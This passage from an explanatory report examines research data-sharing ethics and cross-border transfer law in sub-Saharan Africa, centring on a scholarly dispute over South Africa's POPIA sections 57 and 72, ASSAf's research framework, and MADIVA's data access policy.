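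Denny and colleagues also included junior staff and community representatives, who disagreed with the senior researchers about consent. The senior researchers mostly preferred broad consent, which covers future studies without asking again, because tracing participants is difficult. The junior staff and community representatives wanted researchers to ask again for any new purpose, and a member of a community advisory board said of using her information without asking, "then it is stealing". REDSSA interviewed only professionals, so its interviews were unlikely to capture this view. Moodley had encountered it in an earlier survey of 200 research participants in the Western Cape and Gauteng in 2011 and 2012. She recalled that almost half opposed leaving decisions about later use to an ethics committee and wanted researchers to contact them again.

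## Legal and ethical analysis, and a dispute over South African law

Many of the researchers REDSSA interviewed wanted national law to come first. The project had already compared some of those laws in *Data sharing governance in sub-Saharan Africa during public health emergencies* (Brand, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which Moodley co-wrote. The paper examined the rules on sending personal data abroad in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda, the five countries in the region that publish the most public health research.

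### How strict is each country's law?

Brand and colleagues called a law strict if the sender of data must get the consent of the person concerned and must also notify a data protection authority, get its approval or meet special conditions such as proof of safeguards. They called a law moderate if it offers several alternative grounds for a transfer, including consent, and requires no notice or approval. They classed South Africa, Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia (whose law was still a draft) as strict, and Nigeria as moderate. They cited Ghana, which was not one of the five, as an example of inadequate protection.

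Their entry for South Africa is based on section 72 of POPIA, which bars a transfer unless the recipient is subject to a law, a binding agreement or a corporate group's binding rules that protect the data adequately, or unless another ground applies, such as the person's consent. Although this restricts transfers, it fits the definition of "strict" badly, because consent is only one of the options and section 72 does not require anyone to notify or ask the Information Regulator. Uganda's entry has the same problem. Nigeria's has the opposite problem, because it describes government authorisation of transfers, which should have made the law strict. Brand and colleagues say they did not intend a strict overall classification, and the labels are best read as a rough guide.

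The paper also proposes that a DTA cover at least nine things: the responsibilities of provider and recipient, the purpose, a description of the data, the length of the agreement, who will have access, confirmation that the parties follow the law on processing data, publication of results, ethical clearance, and a way to settle disputes.

The list does not mention passing the data on. Under section 72, an agreement is adequate only if it also restricts further transfers to other countries, so a South African institution that copied only the nine items could fail to meet this requirement. The general promise to follow the law might be enough, but an explicit clause would be safer, especially after the Sanger dispute, in which Stellenbosch complained that a partner had passed its samples on.

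Benefit sharing is not on the list either. Brand and colleagues accept that research ethics might call for it, but point out that data protection laws exist to protect personal information. That is a fair reading of the law, but it leaves REDSSA's value of mutual benefit out of the one contract in which the parties could have made it binding.

### The exchange with Thaldar's group

On 29 November 2023, Donrich Thaldar, a legal scholar at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, and five colleagues published a critique of the paper in the *South African Journal of Science*, which ran it alongside a reply from Brand's team. Thaldar's group worked on DS-I Africa LAW, REDSSA's sister project, so NIH was funding both sides. Jerome Singh, one of Brand's co-authors, belonged to the same law school as Thaldar. The two groups agreed that standard clauses and template agreements would help, but disagreed on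 five points of law.

Brand's team called Ghana's protection inadequate because its Data Protection Act of 2012 contains no provisions on transfers abroad. Thaldar's group answered that the Act counts transmitting data as processing, so its general rules cover transfers. They added that the Act lets sensitive data leave the country only with consent or for medical purposes, which include health research. They also noted that Nigeria recognises Ghana's protection as adequate. Brand's team did not change its assessment, because the Act sets no specific conditions for transfers. It did not address the rule on sensitive data.

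A later review of 12 countries, *Cross-border data sharing for research in Africa* (Staunton, Edgcumbe and colleagues, 2025), supports Brand's team on the narrower point. It reports that Ghana has no specific provisions on transfers. Four of the review's six authors, including Thaldar, had signed the 2023 critique. Even without such provisions, a law may still protect people through its general rules, and Brand's team never showed that Ghana's rules fail to do so.

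Brand's team had written that sending data out of Nigeria requires authorisation from the Attorney General or the national information technology agency. Thaldar's group said that these bodies decide which countries offer adequate protection, that anyone can then send data to an approved country, and that a transfer to any other country needs a ground such as consent or the public interest. Brand's team replied that the 2019 regulation, which was in force when they wrote, put transfers under the Attorney General's supervision, and that a decision on adequacy was a form of authorisation.

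Thaldar's group has the stronger argument here. A hospital that must apply for permission each time is in a very different position from one that can check a list. The correction also explains the original label, because Nigeria does fit the moderate class if case-by-case approval is not required.

Thaldar's group pointed to an exception in Kenya's 2021 regulations that waives both consent and the data commissioner's approval in certain health situations, such as a public health emergency. Brand's team answered that a law can have exceptions and still be strict. That is true, but their paper was about public health emergencies, so its readers needed to know about the exception. The rule is severe in ordinary times, and Staunton and colleagues describe consent as the only ground on which health data can leave Kenya.

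Thaldar's group noted that Brand's table cited section 72 of POPIA but left out section 57. Section 57 requires prior authorisation from the Information Regulator before anyone sends "special personal information", which includes health records, to a recipient in a country without adequate protection. Thaldar's group argued that this requirement applied because the Regulator had published no list of countries with adequate protection and no code of conduct for research was in force. Brand's team replied that a sender needs authorisation only if the foreign country's protection is inadequate, and that a code of conduct, once in force, removes the requirement.

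The omission was real, but correcting it would have helped Brand's team, because a duty to get the Regulator's approval is what their definition of a strict law requires. Staunton and colleagues later left section 57 out of their own account of South African transfers.

Brand and colleagues had described a code of conduct for research from the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) as binding. Thaldar's group pointed out that ASSAf had submitted the code to the Information Regulator, which had not approved it. Brand's team replied that ASSAf itself calls the draft "the Code" and that they had used the term in the same sense. This explains why they called it a code, but they were still wrong to call it binding. The error mattered because a binding code would have freed researchers from section 57.

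Thaldar's group also criticised Brand's team for describing the African Union's data policy framework as still in development, although the Union's Executive Council had endorsed it three months before the team submitted its paper. The reply did not address this.

### Sending records abroad: an example

A team at Stellenbosch that wants to send identifiable health records to a university abroad has to satisfy two separate rules in the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013*. Section 72 determines whether the team may send the records, and section 57 determines whether it must first get the Regulator's approval.

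Section 72 allows the transfer if the foreign university is in a country whose law protects personal data much as POPIA does and also controls further transfers. In that case, section 57 does not apply, because the country's protection is adequate.

If the country has no such law, the team could still satisfy section 72 by signing a DTA that gives adequate protection, or by getting each patient's consent to the transfer. But consent does not improve protection in the other country, and section 57 has no exception for it, so a team that relies on consent alone must notify the Regulator and wait.

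| The team's position | Does section 72 allow the transfer? | Must the Regulator approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| The country has an adequate law | Yes | No |
| No adequate law, but a DTA gives adequate protection | Yes | Unclear |
| No adequate law or DTA, but patients consent | Yes | Yes |
| No adequate law, no adequate DTA, and no consent or other ground | No | Approval would not make the transfer lawful |

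The second row is unclear because section 57 refers to a *country* that does not provide adequate protection "as referred to in section 72", while section 72 concerns what binds the *recipient*. Read literally, section 57 requires approval whenever the country's law is inadequate, however good the contract. But under the Information Regulator's *Guidance Note on Application for Prior Authorisation* (2024), senders should assess whether a law, binding corporate rules or a binding agreement gives adequate protection, which suggests that a good DTA would be enough. This is not explicit in the guidance, so a cautious team would ask the Regulator.

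If approval is needed, the Regulator has four weeks to say whether it will investigate further, which may take up to 13 more weeks. If the Regulator misses its deadlines, the team may presume a decision in its favour. One approval covers repeated transfers as long as the team keeps to what the Regulator authorised. Sending the records without notifying the Regulator is an offence.

The two groups therefore agree on the third row, and on the need for some ground under section 72. They differ on the first row, and on who decides that a country belongs there. Thaldar's group treated the lack of an official list as a reason to apply section 57, as if no country could count as adequate until the Regulator had said so. Brand's team assumed that some countries could already count, without saying who decides. Neither section mentions a list, and the Regulator's guidance, published two months after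 the exchange, leaves the assessment to the sender. Both points favour Brand's team. The worry behind the other reading is still reasonable, since few research offices can judge a foreign legal system with confidence.

POPIA does not cover records from which nobody could be re-identified by any reasonably foreseeable method. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name and the sender keeps the key. Thaldar (2024), in *Data governance in African health research*, argues that such data remain personal information for the sender but not for a recipient who has no access to the key. ASSAf advises that POPIA still applies to pseudonymised data. Many health data sets that leave South Africa are probably pseudonymised, so this disagreement could matter more in practice than the dispute over lists.

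### The research code since 2023

South Africa still has no binding code of conduct for research. On 14 December 2023, two weeks after the exchange appeared, ASSAf (2023) announced that the Regulator had declined to accredit the draft, mostly over formal matters such as its scope and enforcement. ASSAf then stopped seeking accreditation and turned the work into voluntary guidance, which it published on 15 May 2025 and introduced to researchers in *New Framework Demystifies POPIA for Researchers* (ASSAf, 2025).

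A voluntary framework cannot override section 57, so health researchers remain subject to it. In July 2026 the Information Regulator's *Prior Authorisation* page still listed transfers of special personal information to countries without adequate protection as needing approval. ASSAf tells researchers that they may send data to countries with adequate laws or under safeguards such as a DTA, and that they should check the Regulator's current guidance. A researcher could easily conclude from this that a signed DTA is enough without the Regulator's approval.

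The framework covers the reuse of old data more fully, an issue that had troubled the ethics committee members REDSSA interviewed. According to ASSAf, participants may give broad consent to future research. Researchers may sometimes reuse data without asking participants again, for instance where finding them all would take disproportionate effort and safeguards protect their privacy. Commercial use generally requires new consent if participants did not agree to it at the start.

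The main provision on AI is section 71 of POPIA, which predates the current technology. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated profiling, including profiling of health, and have legal or other substantial effects on a person. It could apply if a program alone determined who receives treatment, but training a diagnostic model on old scans would not in itself be such a decision. For research that involves these decisions, ASSAf advises explaining the logic to participants in plain language and giving them a chance to challenge the result.

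Thaldar's group has also tried to make contracts easier to write. Thaldar describes a free DTA template for South African researchers, based on his colleagues' study of what such agreements should contain. The template is close to what the researchers in REDSSA's survey needed and what Brand's team had recommended, although Brand's team wanted data protection authorities to write the templates.

### MADIVA's access policy

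MADIVA (Multimorbidity in Africa: Digital Innovation, Visualisation and Application), a DS-I Africa research hub that studies people with several chronic diseases, has written its own rules for data from South Africa and Kenya. It uses records from about 20,000 households in Agincourt, in rural South Africa, and 33,000 in two informal settlements in Nairobi. Nyachowe, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing protection of participants and other stakeholders with openness*, report that the team spent more than two years writing its data policy, including a week in Nairobi working through the two countries' new privacy laws.

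The team agreed early that each institution would remain custodian of its own data. Later disagreements were mostly between data collectors and data scientists, and much less between people from different countries.

MADIVA removes names and disguises locations, but still treats the data as sensitive because someone might re-identify a person. Its researchers promise not to re-identify anyone, and work on a computer system at the University of the Witwatersrand that records what they do with the data. Outside scientists who want to collaborate apply to a committee on which every contributing institution is represented. If the committee agrees, they also need ethics approval and must sign a DTA. For genomic data, the original ethics committee must also review any new project, because participants gave broad consent on that condition.

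The policy also addresses researchers' fear of being beaten to publication. MADIVA will normally release data within 24 months, with a further 12-month embargo on publishing. This is close to the two or three years of exclusive use proposed by one African researcher whom REDSSA interviewed.

Nyachowe and colleagues helped to create the policy they describe, and they don't report how many outsiders applied or how many the committee refused. They acknowledge that the policy does not yet settle the details of long-term storage or who will sit on the committees that control access after the project ends. Even so, the policy shows that a South African and a Kenyan institution can agree on terms without waiting for their laws to match. Smaller projects may not have the lawyers, ethicist and two years that this agreement required.

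### The 2023 special issue

REDSSA's ethical work appeared mainly in the May 2023 special issue that also carried its two surveys. REDSSA produced the issue with INFORM-Africa, the pandemic research hub NIH had paired it with. In their introduction, Moodley and Rennie argue that Africa is moving from too little health data to a great deal of it, and that this is good only if the right people benefit and the burdens do not fall on others. They think the continent is especially vulnerable at this point because most critical research on data comes from rich countries, public awareness in Africa seems low, and talk of data as the "new gold" recalls the colonial plunder of natural resources. Researchers with foreign funding therefore have to earn trust, even if their intentions are good.

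The claim about awareness is the weakest of the three, and Moodley and Rennie call it a matter for empirical research. Much of the issue depends on it, because several papers are about how to involve people who do not know that anyone is using their data.

The clearest case is research with mobile phone location data, which can show how people move between towns during an epidemic and help governments predict where a disease will spread. Rennie, Atuire and colleagues (2023), in *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa*, argue that phone users do not give valid consent to this research, since most do not know it is happening. They also discuss the privacy of groups and "function creep", in which data collected for one purpose are gradually used for others. If a map of infections led the authorities to single out one settlement, its residents could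 suffer even though the map identified none of them. POPIA offers little help in such cases, because it protects identifiable people.

Rennie and colleagues conclude that community understanding and input are crucial to keeping public trust. This seems right, but a person who objects to tracking still has no way to refuse if the rest of the community approves.

Crowdsourcing, which REDSSA tried with its open call, is one way to reach the public. Suzanne Day and Rennie discuss it in *Data science research in sub-Saharan Africa*. Moodley and Rennie say that such a contest can make communities aware of data science and what it involves, and that studies have found the method can have an effect. But awareness is a modest goal, since a contest can improve a leaflet about data sharing without giving anyone a say in whether the data is shared.

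Two papers on AI are more directly about South African law. As Moodley and Rennie summarise them, Botes wants legislation on AI to include the precautionary principle, which favours caution when a technology's effects are uncertain, and Obasa and Palk warn that POPIA does not account for algorithms that re-identify people in health databases. The second criticism may be a little harsh, because POPIA's test is whether re-identification is reasonably foreseeable, so data could come back under the Act as algorithms improve. But by then many people may have copies, which would be hard to retrieve through the law.

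Sharon Kling and colleagues suggest ethics advisory committees for data science projects, which would give communities more influence than the other proposals. Moodley and Rennie describe these as diverse groups that genuinely represent community interests and help to steer a project, alongside the REC that approves it. The committees could fill a gap, because an REC reviews a plan before the work starts, while many of the hard questions about data come up later, when someone proposes a new use. How well they work would depend largely on who chooses the members and whether a project has to follow their advice. If researchers pick the committee and may ignore it, a project could appear to have the approval of a community that had no power to stop it.
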